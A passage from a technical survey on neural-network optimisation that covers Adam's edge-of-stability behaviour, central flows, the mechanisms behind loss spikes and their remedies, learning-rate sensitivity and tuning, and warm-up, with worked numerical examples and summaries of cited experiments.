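where H is the original Hessian and P is the diagonal matrix of the divisors. Its entry for parameters i and j is Hᵢⱼ/√(pᵢpⱼ). This is the preconditioned Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness.

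| Method | Curvature that matters | Threshold | With momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η | – |
| Momentum, gradients summed | Sharpness | 2(1 + μ)/η | 3.8/η |
| Momentum, gradients averaged | Sharpness | 2(1 + β1)/((1 − β1)η) | 38/η |
| RMSProp | Preconditioned sharpness | 2/η | – |
| Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | 2(1 + β1)/((1 − β1)η) | 38/η |

In the last two rows, the second moment and therefore the divisors are fixed at their current values. The update on a quadratic is then linear, so the earlier derivation still applies. In practice, Adam changes its divisors at every step in response to the gradients, so experiments are needed to determine whether the threshold still applies.

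In 2022 Cohen and colleagues took the second moment from the middle of an Adam run and trained the same network from scratch with that second moment fixed. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there, just as the sharpness does at 2/η under gradient descent. They then ran ordinary full-batch Adam on a fully connected network with five hidden layers, using all of CIFAR-10. The preconditioned sharpness again levelled off at 38/η for every learning rate they chose, which is 95,000 at η = 0.0004 and 760,000 at η = 0.00005. Changing β1 moved the level as the formula predicts. Lowering β2 to 0.9 did not move it, even though the second moment then adapts quickly and treating it as fixed should be least accurate.

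The result also held for a convolutional network and two wide residual networks on image data, and on the fully connected network for eight adaptive methods, including RMSProp, AdamW and AMSGrad. The one consistent exception was that Adam's preconditioned sharpness stopped short of the threshold at extremely small learning rates. When Cohen and colleagues froze the divisors partway through such a run, the sharpness quickly rose to the threshold. They suspect that momentum produces large gradients even when training is stable, and that these gradients keep the divisors growing.

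### Why adaptive methods can enter sharper regions

Gradient descent can regain stability only by moving to a flatter region. An adaptive method can also stay where it is and take smaller steps, because oscillation produces large gradients, which increase the divisors.

RMSProp on the parabola ½x² shows this in isolation, since the curvature there is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent with η = 2.2 diverges, growing by a factor of 1.2 per step. RMSProp with the same η, β2 = 0.9 and ε = 0, starting from x = 1 and v = 1, also grows at first, with x going to −1.20, then 1.38, then −1.48. By then v is large enough that the next step reduces the size of x, taking it to 1.45. After some slower swings, x settles into jumping between +1.1 and −1.1, so RMSProp doesn't diverge but doesn't reach the minimum at 0 either. At these points √v is 1.1 and the preconditioned curvature is 1/1.1, which is exactly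 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues saw the same cycle in a neural network. At η = 0.00005, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold, the gradients grew rapidly along a few directions, the second moment rose, and the preconditioned sharpness fell back. The ordinary sharpness kept rising from cycle to cycle. At a larger learning rate, instability more often ended with both kinds of sharpness falling. In those cases Adam had moved to a flatter region, much as gradient descent would.

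The settings therefore affect the sharpness of the solution Adam reaches. Cohen and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 to a fixed training loss, and the final sharpness was higher when η or β2 was smaller. They suggest that this depends on how fast the divisors adapt compared with how fast the weights move. For the same number of training steps, Adam also found sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum, but momentum with a small learning rate can reach a sharper solution than Adam with a large one. Researchers dispute whether sharper solutions do worse on test data.

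More recent work found that the preconditioned sharpness does not always sit at the threshold. In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Fong and Yang (2026) trained a residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found the preconditioned sharpness well above the threshold for long stretches, particularly with β1 = 0. This can happen, for example, when a parameter has already reached its minimum. Its gradient is zero, so its second moment decays and its preconditioned curvature climbs, possibly far past the threshold, but the parameter does not oscillate because there is no gradient to move it.

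Fong and Yang propose measuring curvature along the direction of the preconditioned gradient instead, which they call the active curvature. It stayed close to the threshold for most of training. They also proved part of the feedback loop for a quadratic that curves in only one direction. With RMSProp, the active curvature cannot stay above or below the threshold by any fixed margin indefinitely, provided that ε is small enough and x never lands exactly on the minimum. For Adam with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the lower bound is almost as tight, since the active curvature cannot stay below about 99.5% of the threshold indefinitely. The upper bound is weaker because momentum lets the error shrink for a while in some runs even though the curvature is too high.

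At the threshold, successive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang observed this in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium. Averaging the weights over successive steps removed much of the resulting oscillation and often gave a lower loss.

### Central flows

Individual oscillations are hard to predict, and with several unstable directions they can be chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore modelled the average path of the weights, using a differential equation they call a central flow. For gradient descent, the weights in this flow move down the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on curvature, and the penalty grows with the average squared size of the oscillations. Only one value of that average makes the penalty cancel progressive sharpening exactly and hold the sharpness at 2/η. In the two-parameter example above, the average of ½x² must equal 0.02, so the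 average of x² must be 0.04.

For RMSProp, the central flow also has to track the divisors, which depend partly on the oscillations. Cohen and colleagues first studied a simplified version of RMSProp with one divisor for all parameters. At the edge of stability, its effective learning rate averages 2/S, where S is the current sharpness. This average does not depend on η. It is the largest rate at which gradient descent would be stable, and this version reaches it without computing a Hessian.

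Ordinary RMSProp has one effective learning rate per parameter. Once the divisors have adjusted to the current weights, the flow predicts that these rates hᵢ minimise

Σ (1/hᵢ + hᵢgᵢ²/η²)

among all sets of rates that keep training stable, where gᵢ is the gradient at the averaged weights. Without the stability condition, the answer would be hᵢ = η/|gᵢ|, the usual RMSProp rate for a steady gradient. The condition forces lower rates where the curvature requires them. As η grows, the second term fades and the rates depend on curvature alone. Doubling η then doubles the size of the oscillations, which doubles the divisors and leaves the effective rates where they were.

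According to the central flow, a larger η at the edge of stability makes the oscillations larger, which strengthens the curvature penalty and steers the weights towards flatter regions, where longer steps are stable. Cohen and colleagues tested this by removing the penalty from the flow for a residual network. The weights then moved into sharper regions, the steps became smaller, and the loss fell more slowly. This indirect benefit can take a while to appear, and a larger η may even slow training in the short run.

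The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues compared the equations with real training runs of six architectures, including a convolutional network, a vision Transformer and a recurrent network, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The central flow generally stayed much closer to the real weights than an equation that leaves out oscillation. It also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the size of the oscillations and, for RMSProp, the running average of squared gradients. The match was somewhat worse for RMSProp than for gradient descent, and it also worsened at large learning rates, after very large spikes, with activation functions that have sharp corners, and often with cross-entropy loss.

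These flows did not cover momentum, so they did not apply to Adam. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, have since derived versions for Adam and AdamW. They tested Adam with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 on three small networks, the largest with about 157,000 parameters, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The preconditioned sharpness of the real runs stayed within a few per cent of 38/η, and the central flow followed the weights more closely than the equation that leaves out oscillation. Central flows take a lot of computation, and they have not been directly tested on a large language model.

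### What full-batch training leaves out

Almost all of these experiments compute the gradient on the whole training set. Ordinary training uses minibatches, which add noise to the gradient. Under SGD, the sharpness then need not settle at any fixed value, and it tends to be lower when batches are small. Adam behaves similarly. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet in 2022, the preconditioned sharpness almost reached 38/η at the largest batch size and stayed further below it at smaller ones. With noisy gradients, 38/η is therefore a rough upper limit on the preconditioned sharpness, and a run can become unstable below that value.

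## Sudden loss spikes in Adam training

A loss spike is a sudden, large rise in training loss that later subsides. It is much bigger than the ordinary fluctuations of training at the edge of stability, and in extreme cases the loss returns to the level of random guessing. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes for language models, the engineers training PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, saw roughly 20 spikes. Each time, they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. When spikes interrupted the training of Meta's OPT, the team lowered the learning rate before restarting.

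Training recovers from narrow spikes by itself within a few steps but needs intervention after wide ones, so some teams roll back automatically only for wide spikes. Some runs never recover. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained 404-million-parameter models that looked healthy for most of the run, but at high learning rates the loss then rose steadily until the end. They call these failures "time-bomb spikes".

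### How the second moment loses track of the gradient

Bai and colleagues attribute loss spikes to a limit on how fast Adam's second moment can fall. A large gradient can raise the second moment at once, but even a gradient of zero only multiplies it by β2 per step. If gradients shrink faster than that, the second moment stops tracking them and decays at its own rate, which they call decoupling.

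On the parabola ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere, Adam with β1 = 0.9 becomes unstable when its effective learning rate η/√v̂ exceeds 38, the threshold derived in the previous section. With η = 0.001, this happens when √v̂ falls below 0.001/38, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, although plain gradient descent would be stable at any η below 2.

With β2 = 0.99, a spike develops as follows:

1. Adam approaches the minimum. Once √v̂ is below about 0.04, θ swings back and forth across zero, and the swings shrink by about 5% per step.
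2. √v̂ can shrink by only 0.5% per step. The gradient soon becomes negligible beside it, and the second moment decays as if there were no gradient at all.
3. The effective learning rate therefore grows by 0.5% per step. It passes 38 after about 1,450 steps, when θ is smaller than 10⁻³⁰.
4. Every step now overshoots by more than the one before. Nineteen steps later the effective learning rate is 10% above the threshold, and θ grows by a factor of about 1.8 per step. The second moment keeps falling, because θ² is still far smaller than v.
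5. When |θ| exceeds √v, the second moment starts to rise. Soon the gradients are large enough to refill it, the effective learning rate drops below 38, and the loss falls again. The cycle can then repeat.

In one such run by Bai and colleagues, the curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, and the second moment did not start to rise until step 845. The delay depends on β2:

| β2 | Steps for √v to fall tenfold without gradients | Gradient that doubles v in one step |
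|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 4.6√v |
| 0.99 | 458 | 10√v |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 32√v |

Several controls support this account. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, the second moment followed the gradient closely, and the loss oscillated slightly without spiking. AdaGrad, which sums all past squared gradients, cannot spike in this way because its effective learning rate never rises. Bai and colleagues ran Adam with ε = 0.001 and η = 0.001, which caps the effective learning rate at 1. The loss then fell smoothly to about 10⁻³⁰⁰, so rounding errors did not cause the spikes on the parabola.

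A smaller η only postpones the problem. Halving η halves the value of √v̂ at which instability begins, and with β2 = 0.99 the second moment decays to that level in 138 more steps. For β1 = 0, Bai and colleagues proved that the sequence above must occur when β2 is high enough. They also proved that a learning rate falling as a power of the step number, such as 1/√t, does not keep Adam stable when β2 is close enough to 1.

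### Predicting a spike from the curvature along the gradient

A network has many directions, and its loss can keep falling while one of them is unstable, because the weights have hardly moved along that direction yet. The preconditioned sharpness therefore gives early and sometimes false warnings. Bai and colleagues use the curvature along the gradient instead. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the loss changes by about

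−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

where H is the Hessian. This is positive, meaning that the loss rises, when gᵀHg/‖g‖² exceeds 2/η. For Adam they put the preconditioned Hessian, scaled to account for momentum, in place of H. They chose this substitution by analogy, so its accuracy for Adam depends on experiments.

In a small network fitting a 50-dimensional function, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179. The curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the loss spiked. On a Transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained in batches of 2,048 sequences, gradient noise made the raw measure unreliable, so Bai and colleagues required the curvature to stay above the threshold for three steps in a row. This criterion matched all seven spikes in the run. It uses the step after the one being judged, so its signal comes one step late.

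Bai and colleagues also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. With β2 = 0.999, the loss spiked several times, and they examined one spike closely. The curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold, and the gradients in some layers had shrunk beforehand, as the mechanism predicts. The evidence at this scale is thin, consisting of that one spike and a comparison of β2 values. They acknowledge that the shape of the loss surface probably also contributes in large models.

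### Which β1 and β2 produce spikes

Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped the settings that lead to spikes. They trained six small models with AdamW on a grid of β1 and β2 values, keeping everything else fixed, including the random seed. Two Transformers learned division and addition modulo 53, and a third learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Two image classifiers were each trained on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures. The sixth model was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, trained on 64 handwritten digits. They then used an algorithm to search each loss curve for large, slow, repeating rises.

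In all six cases, a nearly straight line separated the settings with spikes from those without:

1 − β2 = C (1 − β1)

Spikes occurred where β2 was closer to 1 than on this line. When Tang and colleagues let the power of (1 − β1) vary, its best-fitting values were between 0.75 and 1.05. On the parabola, the boundary was instead close to cubic, at about 15.6 (1 − β1)^3.07.

At β1 = 0.9, the parabola spikes repeatedly only if β2 is above about 0.987, so the usual language-model value of 0.95 should be safe. But the fitted boundary for modular division is about 0.73, and that model did spike at β2 = 0.95. To prevent spikes on this task, the second moment needed a shorter memory than the first.

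### A flat core between steep walls

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss near its minima. They measured the loss along the direction of Adam's preconditioned gradient just before spikes. Very close to the minimum, the loss was a parabola. Slightly further out, it rose much faster, roughly as the distance to the power of 6.5 to 10.9, depending on the model. Beyond that, it grew more slowly. They call this a core–wall landscape.

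The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, produces this shape once a model is confident. For an example that the model gets right, the loss is approximately a sum of terms e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the score of the correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one. If the weights move a distance s, each margin changes by some amount as, and the loss becomes a sum of terms e^(−m + as). The slopes a differ greatly between examples. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then moving away from the minimum multiplies the loss by

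e^((σs)²/2)

At a distance of 1/σ from the minimum, the loss is 1.6 times its minimum value, close to the 1.5 times for a parabola with the same curvature. At 3/σ it is 90 times the minimum value, compared with 5.5 times for the parabola, and at 5/σ it is about 270,000 times. In the modular-division model, 1/σ was about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ and Adam's typical update was 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, so a single ordinary step could leave the nearly parabolic region and reach the much steeper region around it.

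This also explains how a confident classifier can spike even though cross-entropy flattens at high confidence and the sharpness suggests a very stable minimum. The Hessian describes only the core, which can be narrower than one update.

To connect the walls to the boundary, Tang and colleagues ran Adam on one-dimensional losses of the form |x|ⁿ. For n above 2, the boundary became nearly linear, as in the networks. They fitted the formula C = 12(n − 2)/(3n − 4) to these runs, and applying it to the measured walls gave values of C between 3.5 and 3.7. For modular division at β1 = 0.9, this gives a β2 limit of about 0.63, compared with 0.73 in the actual diagram. The estimate is roughly right, but nobody has derived the formula from Adam's equations. All six models were tiny, and most trained on full batches.

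### Flat minima where Adam does not spike

Decoupling can also help. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, studied losses such as ¼x⁴, whose curvature, 3x², falls to zero at the minimum. Here too the second moment decays and the effective learning rate rises, but the falling curvature also raises the largest stable learning rate. If the two rise together, the effective learning rate never exceeds that limit.

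They proved that on ¼x⁴ Adam can settle, without a learning-rate schedule, into a steady state in which each step multiplies x by the fourth root of β2. With β2 = 0.93, x shrinks by 1.8% per step and becomes 100 times smaller in about 250 steps. Under gradient descent x shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, so t must grow 10,000-fold for x to become 100 times smaller.

For β1 = 0.9, the steady state on ¼x⁴ is stable when β2 is above 0.9. In their runs, Adam converged at β2 = 0.91, spiked late in training at 0.895 and oscillated at 0.8. A higher β2 prevents spikes on this curve, whereas it caused them in the six networks. Tang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the quadratic core of real networks' losses, where the curvature stops falling while the second moment continues to decay. Bai, Zhao and colleagues likewise saw spikes return when they added a quadratic term to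 the loss.

### Other causes

Adam's loss can spike on a parabola, where curvature is constant, so these spikes do not require rising sharpness. An older explanation attributes spikes to sharpness, holding that regions of lower loss are also sharper and that training eventually becomes unstable there. Sharpness can still contribute, since full-batch gradient descent, which has no second moment, also becomes unstable as sharpness rises. In real networks, rising sharpness and a shrinking second moment can both push a run towards the same stability threshold.

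*Weight norms* can raise the curvature too. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs so that multiplying the preceding weights by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. Halving those weights quadruples the curvature with respect to them, and weight decay shrinks them continually. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with SGD and found that strong weight decay caused spikes only in networks with normalisation. There, pronounced spikes coincided with periods when a layer's weight norm stayed below a limit they had calculated from the curvature and the learning rate. A 187-million-parameter Transformer also spiked more often as they raised weight decay from 0 to 0.5 and 1. Both nonzero values are far above the 0.1 common for language models, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't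 show how often it matters in practice.

*Limited numerical precision* can start a spike in a model that is almost perfectly confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the score of the correct class exceeds all others by about 16, its probability rounds to 1 and its gradient to 0. The wrong classes still have tiny gradients, which push the weights of the final layer in a common direction. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao et al., 2026) showed that this drift grows until the correct class's lead on some example drops below 16 and its gradient reappears. Adam's second moment is close to zero by then, so the next update is about 40 times larger than the previous one. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed these spikes.

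Spikes can occur without rounding as the trigger, however. Tang and colleagues still found them when they computed the loss of their Shakespeare model in 64-bit arithmetic. Even in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, rounding only triggers the spike, and the update is large because the second moment has become small.

The late failures that Chen and colleagues saw involve rounding in a different place. Adam divides each parameter's update by a different number, which makes the average score over all possible next words drift away from zero. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But language models commonly compute the scores in a 16-bit format that becomes coarser as numbers grow. Between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers, so small differences between scores disappear. Chen and colleagues trained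 models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens. They used a peak learning rate of 0.1, far above normal, to provoke instability in small models. Runs that stored the final layer in 16 bits failed first. Runs that stored it in 32 bits but calculated in 16 failed later, and runs that did both in 32 bits remained stable for all five random seeds.

Bad batches seem to trigger loss spikes more than cause them. Chen and colleagues note that the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints and did not reproduce the spikes. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that had triggered a spike and restored the optimiser's state, another spike followed a few steps later.

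Another explanation is statistical. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (2025) points out that any one parameter rarely receives an update close to Adam's maximum, but a model with billions of parameters will nearly always have some that do. A parameter far off course may then set off a chain reaction in others. If so, spikes should become more common as models grow, although larger models also differ from small ones in batch size, precision and length of training.

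### Remedies

*Lowering β2* shortens how long the second moment lags behind the gradient. In the 187-million-parameter model, β2 values of 0.9 and 0.85 gave fewer spikes than 0.999. But Chen and colleagues used 0.95 and still saw spikes at high learning rates. In the diagrams by Tang and colleagues, lowering β2 within the spiky region brought the spikes closer together before they disappeared. In a small network, Bai and colleagues found that lower values replaced pronounced spikes with smaller, denser oscillations. Lowering β2 therefore reduces the severity of spikes more reliably than their number.

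*Raising ε* caps the effective learning rate at η/ε. When Bai and colleagues raised ε to 0.1 at the start of a spike, the spike did not develop. Liu and colleagues found that ε = 10⁻⁶ made their rounding-induced spikes rarer and 10⁻⁵ eliminated them. A larger ε also slows training. To guarantee stability at β1 = 0.9, ε must be at least η times the sharpness divided by 38, which is about 0.003 for η = 0.001 and a sharpness of 100. Parameters with gradients much smaller than ε would then lose most of Adam's rescaling and train as they do under SGD with momentum. Setting a minimum value for the second moment works the same way, and Bai and colleagues observed that it may also slow convergence.

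*Gradient clipping*, which scales down any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit, is standard in language-model training. The 187-million-parameter model and the models of Chen and colleagues all had loss spikes with the limit set to 1. This is unsurprising, because the effective learning rate becomes dangerously high while gradients are small, and clipping does nothing to small gradients. Once gradients grow, a clipped gradient can still be much larger than a √v of 10⁻⁵.

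Restarting and skipping data allowed PaLM's training to continue, but experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that it leaves the model just as close to the next spike. They also found that ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Changes aimed at a specific cause worked better. Adding a trainable scale to each normalisation layer greatly reduced fast spikes in five matched pairs of runs. For the late failures, using SGD with momentum for only the final layer kept all five runs stable, as did penalising large scores or re-centring the final layer's weights after every step.

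Preventing every spike may not be desirable. Bai and colleagues trained a small Transformer on 1,800 sequences and found that after some spikes its test loss fell quickly, while after others it stopped improving or the model never recovered. The curvature crossed the same threshold in all of these spikes, and no known measurement predicts which kind will occur. In the modular-division task used by Liu and colleagues, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy.

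### Why theory asks for a large β2 and spikes for a small one

The convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires β2 to be close to 1, and closer still when batches are small. The spike experiments suggest a lower β2. These results hold under different conditions, and gradient noise largely determines which one applies to a given run.

Small-batch noise makes a short memory harmful to convergence, but it also protects against decoupling, because it keeps the second moment from decaying far below the noise variance. Suppose that on ½θ² every batch adds a random error with standard deviation 0.001 to the gradient. √v̂ then stays near 0.001 even at the minimum, so with η = 0.001 the effective learning rate stays near 1, far below the stability limit of 38. The noise variance falls as 1/B, where B is the batch size, so the noise alone would keep Adam stable until the batch was about 1,400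 times larger.

With very large or full batches, a high β2 is riskier and less useful, because there is little noise to average out and little to keep the second moment from shrinking toward zero. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues saw spikes in full-batch training of an image classifier but none in a million steps with batches of 256, where examples the model had not yet fitted perfectly kept the second moment from collapsing. The best β2 for the 1.2-billion-parameter language model described earlier also fell as its batches grew.

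The theorem also permits spikes because it limits only the smallest expected gradient. A run can reach a very small gradient, then spike, and still satisfy the theorem.

Noise does not protect every parameter equally. In a language model, the weights for a rare word may receive almost no gradient for many batches, then a large one when the word appears. Their second moment can decay in between, even though the batches are noisy, and it decays faster when β2 is low. Small batches also do not protect against the drift in the final layer, and made the late failures happen earlier in preliminary runs by Chen and colleagues.

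## Sensitivity to the learning rate, warm-up and tuning

An optimiser is sensitive to the learning rate when only a narrow range of rates avoids both instability and slow progress.

### Measuring sensitivity

To measure the range, train the same network at several learning rates and choose a margin, such as 2% above the lowest final loss. The width is the highest learning rate within the margin divided by the lowest. Here is an invented sweep:

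| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 3.30 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.04 | 7.00 |

Losses up to 3.06 are within 2% of the best, so the range runs from 0.0003 to 0.003 and its width is 10.

Sensitivity to the learning rate has to be measured as a ratio because optimisers use η on different scales. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports sweeps of ten first-order optimisers. Once their learning rates were converted to a common scale, their loss curves coincided at low rates and separated only at higher ones.

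*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) defines sensitivity as the average excess over the best loss, divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest rates in the sweep. In the example, sensitivity is 0.19, but it falls to 0.03 without the run at 0.01, while the width is still 10. The measure reflects how much a bad learning rate raises the loss, but a single failed run can dominate it.

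The width depends on other settings, such as Adam's β2. Ma and Yarats (2019), in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization*, trained an ImageNet classifier with Adam. With β2 = 0.999, the error was 34.4% at η = 0.0001, 28.3% at 0.001 and 28.7% at 0.01, so the width is at least 10 if the margin is half a percentage point. With β2 = 0.99, the error was 28.0% at 0.001 and 29.3% at 0.01, so 0.01 falls outside the same margin.

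In that experiment, a learning rate ten times too low did far more damage than one ten times too high. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports the reverse for AdamW on a language task, where a rate five times above the tuned value hurt results much more than one five times below it. In the same tests, some optimisers that tolerated a wide range of learning rates also had weaker results when tuned, so the width of that range means little without the best loss.

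### Does Adam need less tuning than SGD?

People who say that Adam needs less tuning may mean that its default settings work on more tasks, or that its usable range is wider on each task. The evidence is much better for the claim about defaults.

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared fifteen optimisers on eight small problems in more than 50,000 runs. Each optimiser got one run at its default settings and then up to 75 tuning runs. Almost any tuned competitor beat SGD at its default settings, with or without momentum. Adam at its defaults was competitive with tuned optimisers on several problems, but not all. Across all the optimisers, 50 tuning runs improved the median result by about 3.4% over the defaults. None of the eight problems used a Transformer.

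An optimiser can lack a good default learning rate even if it tolerates a wide range of rates on each task. Suppose SGD's best learning rate is 0.01 on one task and 1 on another, while Adam's is 0.0005 and 0.002. If good rates span a factor of 10, centred on the best rate on a log scale, Adam works well on both tasks at 0.001, but no single rate works for SGD, although the two optimisers are equally sensitive on each task. SGD's best rate is likely to vary more between tasks because it depends on the scale of the gradients, which Adam divides out.

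Later evidence comes mostly from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly a training algorithm brings several networks to fixed validation targets. To set the original targets, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compared tuned versions of Adam and SGD on eight tasks. Five of the targets came from NAdamW, a version of AdamW with a look-ahead form of momentum, and three came from SGD with momentum.

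Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, reported the first competition. Some entries could try five settings per task and keep the fastest, while others had to work without any outside tuning. The tuned entries missed the target on 21% of entry-task combinations. The untuned entries missed it on 37%, even though they had three times as long. But one untuned entry, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 10% faster than a NAdamW baseline with five trials, measured on the seven tasks that both completed. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights instead of following a learning-rate schedule.

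In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 settings each of NAdamW and three other methods on each of nine tasks. The learning rate was consistently one of the two most important hyperparameters, and momentum also mattered strongly. For NAdamW, the best 5% of learning rates for two speech-recognition networks barely overlapped, although both networks trained on the same recordings.

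They also measured the cost of using one setting everywhere. Each run's score was the task's time budget divided by the time it needed to reach the target, or zero if it would have needed more than twice the budget:

| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters searched | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean score, best setting for each task | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.28 |
| Mean score, best single setting | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
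| Settings with a mean score of 0.2 or less | 70% | 71% | 1% |

DiLoCo runs AdamW inside a slower outer loop. The failure rates depend on the ranges that Kasimbeg and colleagues searched, so NAdamW's 70% might not hold for other ranges. Still, NAdamW lost about a third of its speed when the same setting was used for all nine tasks.

Trying a few settings at random and keeping the best can recover most of the performance lost by picking just one at random. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested AdamW and Muon with 23 settings each on two small language models and two image classifiers. They averaged validation loss over training. For a single random setting, this average was 7.5% above the best setting's for AdamW and 13.7% above it for Muon. With the best of five random settings, the gap fell to 0.4% for AdamW and 1.7% for Muon.

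Neither AlgoPerf report had an entry that used plain SGD with momentum, and Akhtar and colleagues did not test SGD, so these results do not show whether Adam's usable range of learning rates on a single task is wider than SGD's. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tuned both optimisers but compared their lowest losses, not the widths of their usable ranges. They warn that using the default momentum can also make comparisons misleading, since recent work suggests that SGD needs much higher momentum than the usual 0.9 on language models. Batch size also changes the best learning rate and the width of the usable range, as the next section explains.

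A theorem that holds for any value of a hyperparameter does not remove the need to tune that hyperparameter. Xu gives the example of ADOPT, a variant of Adam that computes the divisor for each gradient without using that gradient. ADOPT has a convergence guarantee for a broad range of β2, but its results in language-model training can still depend on β2.

### Adam's first steps

At the first step, Adam's two moments are m₁ = (1 − β1)g and v₁ = (1 − β2)g², where g is the gradient. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, m₁ is 0.1g and √v₁ is about 0.0316|g|. Without bias correction, Adam would move every parameter by (0.1/0.0316)η ≈ 3.2η, where η is the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With correction, m̂₁ = g and √v̂₁ = |g|, so the step is η.

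Bias correction multiplies the uncorrected step by √(1 − β2ᵗ)/(1 − β1ᵗ), as *AdamD* (2021) writes it. For a parameter whose gradient never changes, the corrected step is always η, and the uncorrected one is too long for more than a thousand steps:

| Step | Step length without correction | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2η | 0.32 |
| 10 | 6.5η | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.2η | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3η | 0.80 |

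RMSProp normally has no bias correction, so its first step is η/√(1 − β2). That is 3.2η with β2 = 0.9 and 10η with β2 = 0.99.

Even with bias correction, Adam's first step is long compared with later ones. Ma and Yarats simulated Adam at a perfect minimum, where every gradient is pure noise and the weights should not move. The first update had size η for every parameter. The median size then fell to about 0.16η within about 40 steps and settled at 0.153η. Later updates are shorter because the first moment averages many random gradients that partly cancel, while at step 1 it contains only one. If a typical weight starts at 0.02 and η is 0.001, the first step changes it by 5%, and every other weight moves at the same time.

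Small changes to the bias correction shorten these steps. *AdamD* drops the correction for the first moment, so its first step is 0.1η. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes GI-Adam, which starts the second moment at the square of the first gradient. The second moment then needs no correction, and applying the correction anyway multiplies η by √(1 − β2ᵗ). With β2 = 0.999, this factor is 0.03 at the first step and 0.8 after a thousand steps.

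### Why warm-up helps

Warm-up means starting with a very low learning rate and raising it to its peak, usually in a straight line, over the first part of training. Some runs fail without it. In *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used Adam to train a Transformer to translate German into English. The training loss fell below 3 with warm-up and stayed around 10 without it.

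Liu and colleagues attribute Adam's need for warm-up to noise in the second moment. After one step, Adam's divisor depends on a single gradient, and if that gradient is close to zero, the effective learning rate is very large. For normally distributed gradients with mean zero, the variance of the effective learning rate is infinite at first and falls as more gradients enter the average. To test this explanation, they spent 2,000 steps updating only the second moment, with the weights frozen, and then trained normally. The run no longer needed warm-up. They also proposed RAdam, which shrinks Adam's early steps according to a formula for the variance of the effective learning rate.

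Ma and Yarats object that the variance of the divisor is the wrong quantity to look at. A tiny first gradient makes the divisor tiny, but it makes the numerator equally tiny, so the first update has size exactly η however much the effective learning rate varies. They attribute the need for warm-up to the large norm of the early updates. The frozen-weights experiment does not settle which explanation is right, because a better estimate of the divisor also changes the size of the first updates.

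They also showed that RAdam is four steps of SGD with momentum followed by Adam with a fixed warm-up that depends only on β2 and the step number. A plain linear warm-up over 2/(1 − β2) steps did as well as RAdam on ImageNet and on a language model. That is 2,000 steps for β2 = 0.999 and 40 for β2 = 0.95. By contrast, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues warm up for 10% of the run.

The third explanation is curvature. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, argue that training often starts in sharply curved regions and that warm-up moves the weights to flatter ones, where a higher learning rate is stable. For example, if the target learning rate for gradient descent is 0.1, the stability threshold is a sharpness of 20. If the sharpness starts at 100, training at the target rate from the start multiplies the error along the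 steepest direction by 9 at every step. Starting with a learning rate of 0.01 is stable, because the threshold is then 200. As the learning rate rises, the threshold falls gradually, and small oscillations can push the sharpness down with it. Gilmer and colleagues found that warm-up could improve stability as much as normalisation layers or specially designed initial weights.

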